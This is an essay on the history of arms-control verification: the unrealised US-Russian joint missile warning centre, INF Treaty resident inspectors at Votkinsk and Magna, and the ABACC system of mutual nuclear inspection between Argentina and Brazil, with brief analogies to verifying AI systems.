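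Missile defence had also made both governments less willing to compromise. Clinton signed a 1999 law committing the United States to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, and Russia objected that deployment would break the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Steinbruner thought the two presidents turned to the warning centre in 2000 partly to work around this dispute. Bush was keener on missile defence than Clinton and less interested in working with Russia. Alberque and colleagues attribute the centre's failure to disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, in which the paperwork stopped construction and poor relations left the governments no reason to fix it.

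The United States kept trying to revive the idea, now in talks on missile defence in Europe. In 2007 it offered to share warning data at joint centres in Moscow, near Brussels or both, according to a chronology in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021). NATO and Russia suspended their work on missile defence after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. In Moscow in 2011, US defence secretary Robert Gates again proposed joint data centres.

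In 2012 a group led by a former American national security adviser, a former head of Russian foreign intelligence and a former German defence minister proposed that Russia and NATO pool all their warning data in real time and send it to jointly staffed centres (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). At its Chicago summit that May, NATO proposed two joint centres, one to combine data and one to plan operations. Neither proposal led to a working centre. Putin dissolved the Russian government's working group on the subject in October 2013, and the Pentagon suspended all military contacts with Russia in March 2014 after the annexation of Crimea.

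### Steinbruner's warning about a crisis

Steinbruner doubted that the Moscow centre would have been safe even if it had opened. The Americans involved regarded the terms as a major gesture, because Russia would have received essentially the same information that the United States had long given its allies. He did think that on an ordinary day Russian officers could easily have confirmed that no attack was under way and identified any launch.

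In a confrontation, the officers would have needed more detail than the reports provided. The reports would have shown whether there was one missile or several, but not whether there were 2 or 200. They would have given the launch direction only to the nearest degree. On a flight of 8,000 kilometres, that rounding alone can shift the projected landing point by about 50 kilometres to either side. The agreement left the precision of the reported impact area for later talks. The reports would also have included no margins of error, so if Russian radar data had differed from an American report, the officers could not have told whether the cause was ordinary imprecision or deception.

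Such gaps matter more for Russia because its nuclear forces are more exposed to a surprise attack and it has relied on being able to retaliate quickly. American air operations near Russia could make Russian commanders fear an attack and rely heavily on the centre when its limits were most dangerous. Steinbruner feared that a centre would earn a good reputation over quiet years and then fail in its first real crisis. In Podvig's account, this could happen if one side detected what looked like an attack and the other side's data did not show it. The centre would exist to resolve that conflict, but in a crisis the missing report might itself look suspicious.

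An American false alarm supports part of this argument. On 9 November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape of a massive Soviet attack into a computer at Cheyenne Mountain, and missile crews began preparing to launch. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), American leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw data from their own satellites. The United States withheld this kind of data from the Russians in Colorado and would have withheld it again in Moscow.

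Russian experts suggested starting by sharing full detail on one region that worried both countries, such as Iran. But American sensors work in much the same way everywhere, so detailed reports on Iranian missiles would have revealed how well the United States could track Russian ones. Steinbruner thought the United States would still have gained more by ensuring that Russia could not mistake a false alarm for an attack than it would have lost by exposing some of its technology.

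### Forden's objection

Geoffrey Forden, a physicist who had analysed Russia's warning system for the US Congress, thought the whole approach was mistaken. The Cato Institute's *Reducing Common Danger*, which summarises his argument, calls the centre "inherently ineffective" because the Russians might not believe American data. The American government would send Moscow the same all-clear whether or not it was planning a surprise attack, so the message could not reassure anyone who seriously feared one.

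In September 1983, a Soviet satellite detected sunlight reflected off clouds and gave a false warning of five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. An American officer sitting beside him could have truthfully said that nothing had been launched, but Petrov would have expected to hear the same thing during a real attack, so he would have had little reason to rely on it.

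Putting crews in the same room doesn't stop a country from showing false data as long as it controls its own screens. An early description of the Moscow centre had American and Russian officers sitting at their own national displays, free to look over one another's shoulders. The final agreement called instead for processed reports from unnamed sources, which would have made a lie easier to keep up. But even under the earlier arrangement, a Russian officer would have been looking at a display that the Americans supplied.

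Some Russians suspected instead that Washington wanted to use the centre to study the gaps in their warning system without helping to close them. The gaps were serious. Forden and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2000 Russia's satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day.

Forden wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own warning system, because Russian officers would have more reason to believe its warnings than American data. Russia had seven finished warning satellites that it had not launched, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that launching them would cost about $200 million. Sending filtered American data to Moscow over a dedicated telephone line would have been cheaper, at about $5 million over five years.

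Podvig, who had written with Forden in 2000, rejected the repair plan in 2006. He argued that Russian commanders had adjusted to a failing warning system by relying on it less in peacetime, and that their distrust protected against false alarms. A sudden repair, he thought, could raise their confidence faster than it improved the equipment. He wanted both countries to quietly take their missiles off alert, so that neither could launch them immediately in response to a mistake. His argument depends on how Russian officers respond to a warning, which is hard to check because Russia has never said how much it relies on launching before enemy missiles land.

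### What a centre could have done about the Norwegian rocket

The best reply to these objections is that most alarms do not begin with a planned attack. On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident, the main American submarine-launched missile. Its last stage reached similar speeds and heights, a spent stage trailed behind it at a similar distance, and it shed its nose cone at a similar point.

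The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding high above that path could have blinded Russian radar before a larger attack. Russian satellites showed that no missiles had left the American missile fields, but they could not detect whether submarines had fired. The Russians tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, and then ended the alert.

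Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. The Los Angeles Times wrote that President Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack. Forden and colleagues say only that Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm and that little else is known about what happened in the chain of command. Russian experts have answered that the episode proved their system worked. In any case, a few facts could have cleared up the alarm.

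The Moscow centre's reports could have supplied them. The reports would have given the launch point to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is less than 2 kilometres), which would have pointed to a known research site on land instead of a submarine at sea. Russian officers could have compared the reported place and direction with the track on their own radar.

This answers part of Forden's objection, because Russia can check an explanation of something its radar has detected much more easily than an assurance that nothing is happening elsewhere. In 1995 a report about the rocket could have explained the object on the radar screen. Russia could not have checked an American assurance that no submarine had fired from the Pacific, since it had neither radar nor satellites covering that approach.

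The agreement would probably have required such a report from the first phase. It defined a space launch vehicle as a rocket that delivers an object into orbit or outer space, which seems to include an American research rocket carrying instruments into space. It also covered American launches from other countries' territory. But it allowed rare, unspecified exceptions for space rockets.

Sending the launch notice through a different channel was a possible alternative to a joint crew. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch beforehand, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that sending it through Russia's risk reduction centre, which is part of the defence ministry, would have prevented the alarm. That would have been cheaper than a shared building in Moscow and would not have required Russian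 officers to sit with Americans. The joint centre would have been useful as a backup, because American satellites would probably have spotted the rocket and the crew in Moscow could have reported it without the Norwegian notice.

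## Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Russian officers in Colorado had to rely on whatever data the Americans gave them. Eleven years earlier, American inspectors had begun checking Soviet missiles with their own tape measures outside a factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The two teams worked separately, each living near the other country's plant and checking what came out while escorts from the host country watched.

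### Two missiles that looked alike

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned types, the SS-20, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed.

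According to the official American history of the inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike, and the missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-25 had three stages, one more than the SS-20. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, 20 centimetres shorter than the SS-25's.

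Scott Ritter, a US Marine officer on the first inspection team, traces the idea of resident inspectors to an earlier stage of the talks, when the Soviets wanted to keep some SS-20s in Asia and the Americans asked to watch the factory in return. In *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, he recalls that the Soviets disliked this so much that they agreed to give up every SS-20. In November 1987, weeks before the signing, the Soviets disclosed how closely the SS-25 resembled the SS-20. The negotiators then revived the plan but left most of the procedures for later.

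The United States was not making any missile that resembled a banned one, but it opened the Magna plant, which had produced motors for the banned Pershing II, to Soviet inspectors for reciprocity. After the treaty's second year, both countries would lose the right to keep inspectors at the gates if the Soviets went 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled the SS-20.

### The routine at the gate

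Each country could station up to 30 inspectors, day and night, for up to 13 years. At Votkinsk, the inspectors patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched its exits but could not go inside. Unlike an embedded evaluator in an AI company, they saw only finished products leaving the plant.

The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, required the Soviets to declare, before a shipment reached the gate, whether it was large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage. The Americans could weigh and measure any vehicle, but had to let smaller loads go. If the Soviets said a large load contained no such missile, they had to demonstrate it. If they declared a missile, the Americans could measure its canister and take an X-ray image of the contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside an open canister, though the missile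 had to stay in it.

Eight random checks would deter some cheating, but a small number of hidden missiles could easily escape them. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the plant shipped 40 missiles in a year and one was an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. The inspectors would have a 20% chance of opening that canister. If there were five hidden SS-20s, their chance of finding at least one would be about 69%:

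1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.69

The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was supposed to close this gap by measuring the second stage of every missile that left. The inspectors worked without it for the first 20 months. *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today* (Ritter, 2019) describes them squeezing into railcars with clipboards and tape measures. They gave up on the rail scales, which were too hard to maintain.

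The length of a rocket stage gave both sides an objective test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the two missiles as a precedent for AI verification but notes that AI has no comparable measurement. Experts do not yet agree on any method for identifying a system's harmful behaviour in advance.

At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether large cargo exceeded the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage, initially 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

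The hosts took part in record-keeping at both sites. Escorts observed and certified the measurements, and the host could add comments to the monthly report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, each country kept an original copy.

Each country also had a reason to treat its guests well, because its own inspectors were at the other country's site. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked how the Americans were treating the Soviet team in Utah. The two American commanders who alternated at Votkinsk, Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell, often flew to Magna on their trips home to find out.

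The visiting country paid for its inspectors' stay. The Soviets chose a $1.6 million housing complex near Magna with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans had three dormitories and an office building put up beside the Votkinsk plant, and ten US Air Force cargo flights brought in supplies in January 1989. A contractor supplied 23 of the American staff, including engineers, linguists and chefs.

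### The CargoScan dispute

The United States planned to have CargoScan running by the end of 1988. Building and testing it took much longer, and the two governments did not sign detailed rules for its use until December 1989. The United States declared it ready in February 1990.

The Soviets disagreed, raising concerns about data storage on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector who was there, adds in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they worried about the effect of powerful X-rays on the missile's solid fuel. They also feared that the images would reveal design details. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported a further Soviet complaint that the machine did not match the technical description in the signed rules.

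Ritter partly blames the Americans, who lacked the detailed drawings that might have shown the machine would collect nothing extra. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the December rules already entitled him to use the machine.

Both sides were under pressure at home. Senator Jesse Helms and other American opponents of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that the treaty could not be verified. The Soviet defence ministry had warned the plant of fines for late deliveries.

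On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans measured it by hand, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, but both sides agreed to park the car in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked. They watched it together for eight days. Lifflander recalls that the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor while the group threw a foam football around. The Soviets said fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half joking, whether the Americans would help pay. A Washington Post column claimed Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans, which Lifflander denies.

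On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the car would leave without a scan and that others would follow. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25. The car then left, and two more missiles went out the same day after manual inspections, also without scans.

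James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who took five days to agree on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site, the changes did not reduce what the machine could do under the agreed rules. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. Ritter gives much of the credit for the compromise to a junior American officer, John Sartorius, while the official history credits the visiting delegations.

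Lifflander writes that the Americans classed the episode as a treaty "ambiguity", not a violation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, had once testified that he would choose satellites over on-site inspection because inspections could raise ambiguities.

The inspectors' presence helped contain the dispute, since both sides could keep the first missile in view while diplomats talked. The right to open a canister probably helped more, because it gave the Americans another way to identify that missile. But the inspectors could not stop the trains, and senior officials had to apply pressure to get the machine running.

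### Violations found and ruled out

Another dispute began on 25 December 1993, when Russia sent what it called a training model of a new intercontinental missile out of the plant. Schneider's *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty* (2014) reports that Russia refused to let the Americans use all the inspection procedures. An empty canister also left the plant. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997) found that the two exits broke several treaty provisions. The Russian foreign ministry expressed regret and said the canister had been released because of a misunderstanding at the plant. The agency recorded no further such incidents.

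The eventual settlement replaced the American right to image a canister's contents with "selective imaging". Schneider, a longstanding critic of Russia's treaty record, considers this an amendment that bypassed the US Senate. The inspection protocol let the two governments agree, without amending the treaty, on measures to improve inspections, but it is debatable whether giving up part of an inspection right counts as one.

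These disputes concerned procedures, and neither involved a hidden SS-20. The Soviets destroyed the last of their 654 SS-20s in May 1991. Watching one plant could not rule out secret production at another, but the scans made it much harder to hide SS-20s in SS-25 shipments.

The gate rules also covered only ballistic missiles. In January 2014 the United States told its NATO allies that Russia had tested a new ground-launched cruise missile, a type of weapon the inspectors at Votkinsk had never been sent to look for. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019.

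### Did living beside the plant change attitudes?

During the first year, Connell told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", according to the Federation of American Scientists text. By 2012 he had "the greatest respect" for the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with, but he told The Moscow Times in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that he had little optimism about future cooperation because of the Russian government's mindset.

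Other accounts are warmer. Lifflander counts at least half a dozen marriages that began at Votkinsk. Ritter recalls that a Soviet doctor played a major part in saving an inspector who had a heart attack, and that Americans and Soviets later worked together to save an eight-year-old Russian girl. He calls Connell and Englund "ardent Cold Warriors transformed into Pioneers of Peace".

Ritter also says that the inspectors lived among the people of Votkinsk. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, described a more isolated life in a letter that the official history reprints. Thirty people lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day in advance for permission to leave, the Soviets often refused, and escorts went with them everywhere. Both accounts may be accurate, since the first inspectors stayed in a hotel in the city before moving into the compound. In Utah, Soviet inspectors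 spoke to community groups and went to sports events, but could not visit private homes.

These stories show that friendships formed, but they are weak evidence that the posting changed how inspectors saw the other country. The Pentagon chose mainly officers who had already studied Russian and the Soviet Union. People who enjoyed the experience were probably more likely to write about it, and Lifflander and Ritter wrote their accounts more than twenty years later. Ritter was also promoting a book and calling for a return to arms control. What the stories report about Soviet plant workers comes mostly from American friends. Gorbachev's reforms were changing Soviet society at the same time, so attitudes might have softened anyway.

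Secrecy made the accounts harder to check. The treaty barred inspectors from disclosing what they had learned, even after they left the job, unless their government gave permission. When Ritter drew on inspection reports for an article in 1991, the Pentagon objected. He wrote his full account only after the treaty collapsed.

### The closures of 2001 and 2009

Gate monitoring had a clearer influence on later treaties. American and Soviet negotiators followed the inspectors' early work closely while negotiating START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. START also included resident inspectors, and the Americans at Votkinsk added START monitoring to their existing work in January 1995. The Americans also monitored a plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, until that May.

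START did not allow X-ray imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US agency that ran the monitoring. Inspectors measured and looked at the canisters, and recorded a unique identifier on each missile. The negotiators had kept the resident inspectors but dropped the X-ray machine that caused the 1990 dispute.

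INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ran out. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, and the Russians left Magna. START had also given Russia the right to monitor a missile plant at Promontory, Utah. That right had lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile assembled there. For the next eight years, only Russia hosted resident inspectors.

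This imbalance helps explain why the arrangement ended. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) cites a source close to the talks on a successor treaty who said that Russia opposed any further monitoring of missile plants. Experts told AFP (2009) that Moscow saw the monitoring as asymmetrical and as a concession by a weak Soviet Union.

American politicians argued over who had given up the monitoring at Votkinsk. The George W. Bush administration had left it out of a proposal it sent to Moscow in late 2008. Paula DeSutter, the official responsible, told The Washington Times (2009) that the proposal did not limit missiles, so there was no need to count every one Russia built. She said the Obama administration, which did want limits, could have put the monitoring back. Obama officials told Congress they were stuck with the earlier deal. In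 Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009), the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis was astonished by DeSutter's argument, since the Bush administration must have known when it made the offer that Obama was likely to win the election.

The inspectors left on 4 December 2009, a day before START expired. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. The new treaty required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled long-range missile left Votkinsk, and to report its arrival elsewhere, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. These notices helped American satellites track the missile. Each missile also had a unique identifier, which inspectors could check at Russian bases.

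In *The New START Treaty* (2010), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee judged that lighter checks would be enough because Russia was building far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union had, and 15 years of START inspections had taught the Americans a great deal about Russian forces. It doubted that Russia could build enough extra missiles for a militarily significant hidden force.

The United States lost its own count of missiles at the factory. This mattered because mobile missiles are hard to find once a country has deployed them, as Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains. Under New START, the United States depended on Russia to announce each new missile, then used satellites and up to 18 inspections a year to look for discrepancies. Russia was already refusing those inspections before it suspended its participation in 2023. A team at Votkinsk might have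 kept counting missiles, but Russia could have sent it home too.

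## Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants

Argentina and Brazil put their nuclear inspectors under one agency that belongs to both countries, whereas the American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for their own government and left when a treaty expired. Since 1992 the agency has sent inspectors from each country into the other's nuclear plants. They verify that both countries are keeping their promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

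### Two programmes outside international inspection

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had military governments and refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, could examine only the parts of their programmes that involved foreign suppliers.

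Argentina built a plant at Pilcaniyeu, near Bariloche, to enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, at higher levels, bomb material. Brazil's armed services ran separate programmes. The navy developed enrichment centrifuges, officially to make fuel for a submarine, while the army planned a reactor that could have made plutonium and the air force experimented with lasers. According to Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, the programmes were separate because the services competed for tight budgets, not because of a grand plan.

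Historians disagree about how seriously either country wanted a bomb. José Sarney, Brazil's president from 1985 to 1990, confirmed in 2005 that the military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina, as Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test*. A secret Brazilian government paper of 1984 listed nuclear explosives among the programme's aims, though it called them peaceful. In 1986 newspapers revealed a possible nuclear test site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which the government denied until 1990. But according to Americas Quarterly (2015), documents that experts reviewed at a 2012 conference showed that neither country had come close to a full weapons programme and that foreign intelligence agencies had overestimated both.

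### From presidential visits to a joint agency

In 1983 Argentina told Brazil that it could enrich uranium before announcing it publicly. Brazil did the same in 1987, when its president, José Sarney, sent a personal letter to the Argentine president, Raúl Alfonsín. That July Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had never opened to the public. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's secret enrichment centre at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney went to a nuclear site at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, in November.

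A president on a tour can't tell how much uranium a plant has produced, so the visits verified very little. They were more useful as a signal that each government would give up some secrecy. Spektor adds that the visits helped both presidents assert civilian control over the nuclear programmes, against the objections of some military officers.

In November 1990 the next two presidents, Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material and on reciprocal inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Collor also publicly closed a shaft at Cachimbo. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement that banned both from testing, making or acquiring any nuclear explosive. This closed a loophole, since both had claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which require much the same device as a bomb.

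The July agreement also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In December the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA, which brought all nuclear material in both countries under international inspection as well. It took effect in March 1994.

### Who works for ABACC

A commission of four, two from each country, sets ABACC's guidelines. The secretariat, based in Rio de Janeiro, has six Argentine and six Brazilian members. An Argentine and a Brazilian serve as secretary and deputy secretary, and they swap roles every year.

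The inspectors keep their jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) argues that this makes them more effective, presumably because they know how such plants run. Each government nominates its inspectors and the commission appoints them. During a mission they answer to ABACC's secretary and may not take instructions from their own government.

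ABACC's 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections in 2025. That year, 75 facilities were subject to their checks, ranging from power reactors and enrichment plants to small laboratories and storerooms.

Brazil hosted more inspection than Argentina in 2024, although Argentina had twice as many facilities. Argentine inspectors spent 387 working days in Brazil, while Brazilian inspectors spent 156 in Argentina. One reason was the transfer of used fuel at Brazil's Angra 2 power station, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Brazil also received 15 of the year's 17 unannounced inspections. Brazil may find this imbalance easier to accept than Russia found the one at Votkinsk, because the same rules cover every plant in both countries, and Argentina would face similar visits if it did similar work.

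### An inspection from start to finish

An inspection of a Brazilian fuel factory begins with the factory's accounting records, in which the operator logs uranium as it arrives, changes form and leaves. Brazil reports these figures to ABACC, which checks them, keeps central accounts for both countries and sends monthly updates to the IAEA. *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) contains the four-party text that sets out this procedure.

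ABACC then calls up Argentine inspectors, who go to the factory with IAEA inspectors. They first compare the factory's books with the reports sent to ABACC in Rio. Then they check the books against the uranium by counting containers, measuring some with portable instruments and taking samples for a laboratory. ABACC and the IAEA must take their samples together from the same randomly chosen items, so that their results can be compared directly.

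Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A broken seal would show that somebody had opened a container, and the footage would show whether anyone had moved it. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium particles, which may reveal undeclared work. In 2024 ABACC used 1,265 seals, made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, and took 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples.

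ABACC sends its inspection reports to the IAEA. Each year ABACC's secretariat reviews the results from all the plants and decides whether the two countries have kept their commitments. For 2024 it found no evidence that either had broken them. The IAEA makes its own assessment. If its board decides that the agency can't rule out a diversion of material to weapons, the board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

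The agreement also protects secrets. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs. A country can require IAEA staff to read especially sensitive design documents at the country's offices or ABACC's, without taking copies. State-to-state AI testing could adopt the same rule.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, Brazil's wish to protect its secrets conflicted with the IAEA's duty to inspect the enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio, where a state company was installing navy-designed centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outward. A plant connects many centrifuges in groups called cascades to enrich the gas step by step.

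IAEA inspectors who visited early that year found parts of the site and its equipment concealed. According to Arms Control Today, Brazil said its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier technology and that competitors could copy them by sight. Squassoni and Fite attribute the claimed advantage to using two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil reportedly wanted to keep the sensitive parts covered because it worried that two hours would not be enough time to cover them before inspectors came in.

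Another rumoured explanation was that Brazil was hiding a design it had secretly obtained from Germany or Pakistan. If so, the panels hid an embarrassing past acquisition and were little evidence that Brazil planned to build a bomb. But the dispute came at a bad time, because the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

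Brazil offered to let the inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and to take samples in the surrounding area. These tests can reveal a good deal without a view of the machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, of which 0.71%, or 7.1 kg, is uranium-235. The plant turns it into 111 kg of fuel-grade uranium at 4% and 889 kg of waste at 0.3%. Apart from small losses and whatever is still inside the machines, both the total weight and the uranium-235 have to balance:

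111 + 889 = 1,000 kg

(111 × 4%) + (889 × 0.3%) ≈ 7.1 kg

If the operator held back 10 kg of the enriched uranium, the output would be 10 kg short. Inspectors can detect the shortfall by weighing cylinders and analysing samples, without seeing the centrifuge bearings.

However, this calculation covers only the uranium that inspectors know about and can measure. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* warned that hidden connections among the centrifuges could let Brazil stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors thought the plant was less efficient than it was. To rule this out, inspectors needed to see the pipework much more than the bearings.

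Brazil and the IAEA compromised. On 18 October Brazil announced that inspectors could see the pipes and valves while panels hid the other components. The head of its nuclear commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access", according to Arms Control Today. Three inspectors came the next day. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that they had accepted Brazil's limits for that visit and would judge whether the limits impeded their work. A team returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design, though the IAEA was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

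By the end of the year, Brazil had apparently won the right to cover the bearings in the first four cascades. In return, it had to redesign the casings of later machines, presumably so they would not need panels. The inspection plan added monitoring at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. The plant opened in May 2006, as Morrison notes in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

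Brazil had a precedent, because the IAEA had for years accepted shields around centrifuges at a navy pilot plant. The Wisconsin Project answered that Resende would be able to enrich far more uranium than the pilot plant. This objection is serious because inspectors who can measure a plant's output to within 1% might miss 1 kg in a plant that makes 100 kg a year, but 100 kg in one that makes 10 tonnes. The compromise was still a reasonable example of managed access, because Brazil kept its centrifuge bearings secret and the inspectors could see the parts most relevant to their question. The IAEA keeps such arrangements confidential, so outsiders can't judge exactly how much uncertainty it accepted.

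ABACC (2025) reported that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course in December 2025 on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. Part of the course took place at the Resende plant.

### Fuel for a nuclear submarine

Brazil's navy still wants a nuclear-powered submarine, which would be harder to inspect than Resende. The four-party agreement allows nuclear propulsion, since a submarine reactor is not an explosive. But fuel inside a submarine is out of inspectors' reach for long periods, and a navy won't tell foreigners where the vessel is or how its reactor works.

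Under the agreement, special procedures would replace the ordinary checks, but only while the fuel was in use for propulsion. Brazil would have to promise not to use the fuel for weapons during that time and keep the IAEA informed of the fuel's total quantity and composition. The ordinary checks would resume when the fuel returned to other nuclear work. The IAEA would have no right to approve the submarine project or see classified information about it.

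The agreement leaves the details to a later arrangement between Brazil and the IAEA. Brazil would notify the IAEA through ABACC, but ABACC would not be a party to the arrangement, so it may have little influence over the hardest case it faces. The subject is on ABACC's agenda, and its secretary lectured on safeguards and the nuclear submarine in April 2024. Squassoni and Fite expected the withdrawal of fuel for military use to be a difficult issue to resolve. They also noted that a plant making submarine fuel, even at 20% enrichment, would need much more intrusive inspection.

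### Are neighbours too lenient?

Inspectors from a friendly neighbour may be reluctant to cause trouble. ABACC's inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, so an Argentine who is strict in Brazil may expect Brazilians to be strict in Argentina. The two governments also share an interest in showing the world a clean record.

Before ABACC existed, Argentine officials knew about Brazil's Cachimbo test site, a serious warning sign, although Brazil had never officially told them about it. They chose not to let it disrupt the two countries' growing cooperation. Spektor explains that they understood the Brazilian programme well enough to know how limited it was. They seem to have been right, but officials who cared as much about the relationship might have made the same choice if the danger had been real.

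Defenders of the system reply that a neighbour has the most to fear from a secret bomb, so it has a strong reason to inspect carefully. They also note that the IAEA inspects the same plants. The agreement requires the agency to make independent measurements, so the two countries could not hide missing material just by inspecting each other leniently.

This second check is only partly independent. The IAEA receives the plants' accounts through ABACC and must consider ABACC's work when deciding how much to inspect. The two agencies also share equipment, and ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. Sharing saves money and spares the plants duplicate visits, but a faulty camera or false report could mislead both agencies.

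ABACC also lacks a good way to find material that a country never declares. A former head of Brazil's atomic energy agency claimed in 2005 that the military had kept working on a bomb after Collor ended the programme, and had obtained enough enriched uranium for one from an unnamed source. The Brazilian government vehemently denied this. If the claim were true, routine audits of declared uranium would probably have missed the material.

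The IAEA's Additional Protocol gives it wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work in countries that sign one. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had done so by 2005. Some former ABACC officials have opposed signing, arguing that it would turn inspectors into something like spies and damage the trust ABACC depends on. But forgoing the wider access leaves a serious gap, since a government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to build it somewhere inspectors were not looking.

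ABACC's clean record doesn't prove that the two governments have been honest, because lenient inspectors could also produce one. For declared material, honesty is the more likely explanation because the IAEA also inspects it.

### Did the agency create the trust?

The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* credits Presidents Sarney and Alfonsín more than mutual inspection with ending the nuclear rivalry between Brazil and Argentina. It says the two presidents faced crises over a dam, Argentina's enrichment plant and Cachimbo, and took a "leap of faith" that stopped their countries from competing harder. Supporters of ABACC often credit mutual inspection.

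The dates suggest that ABACC does not deserve the main credit. Before its first inspections in 1992, the presidents had toured each other's secret plants and both countries had renounced nuclear explosives. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* describes the agency as the result of a process of building trust that began with a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980.

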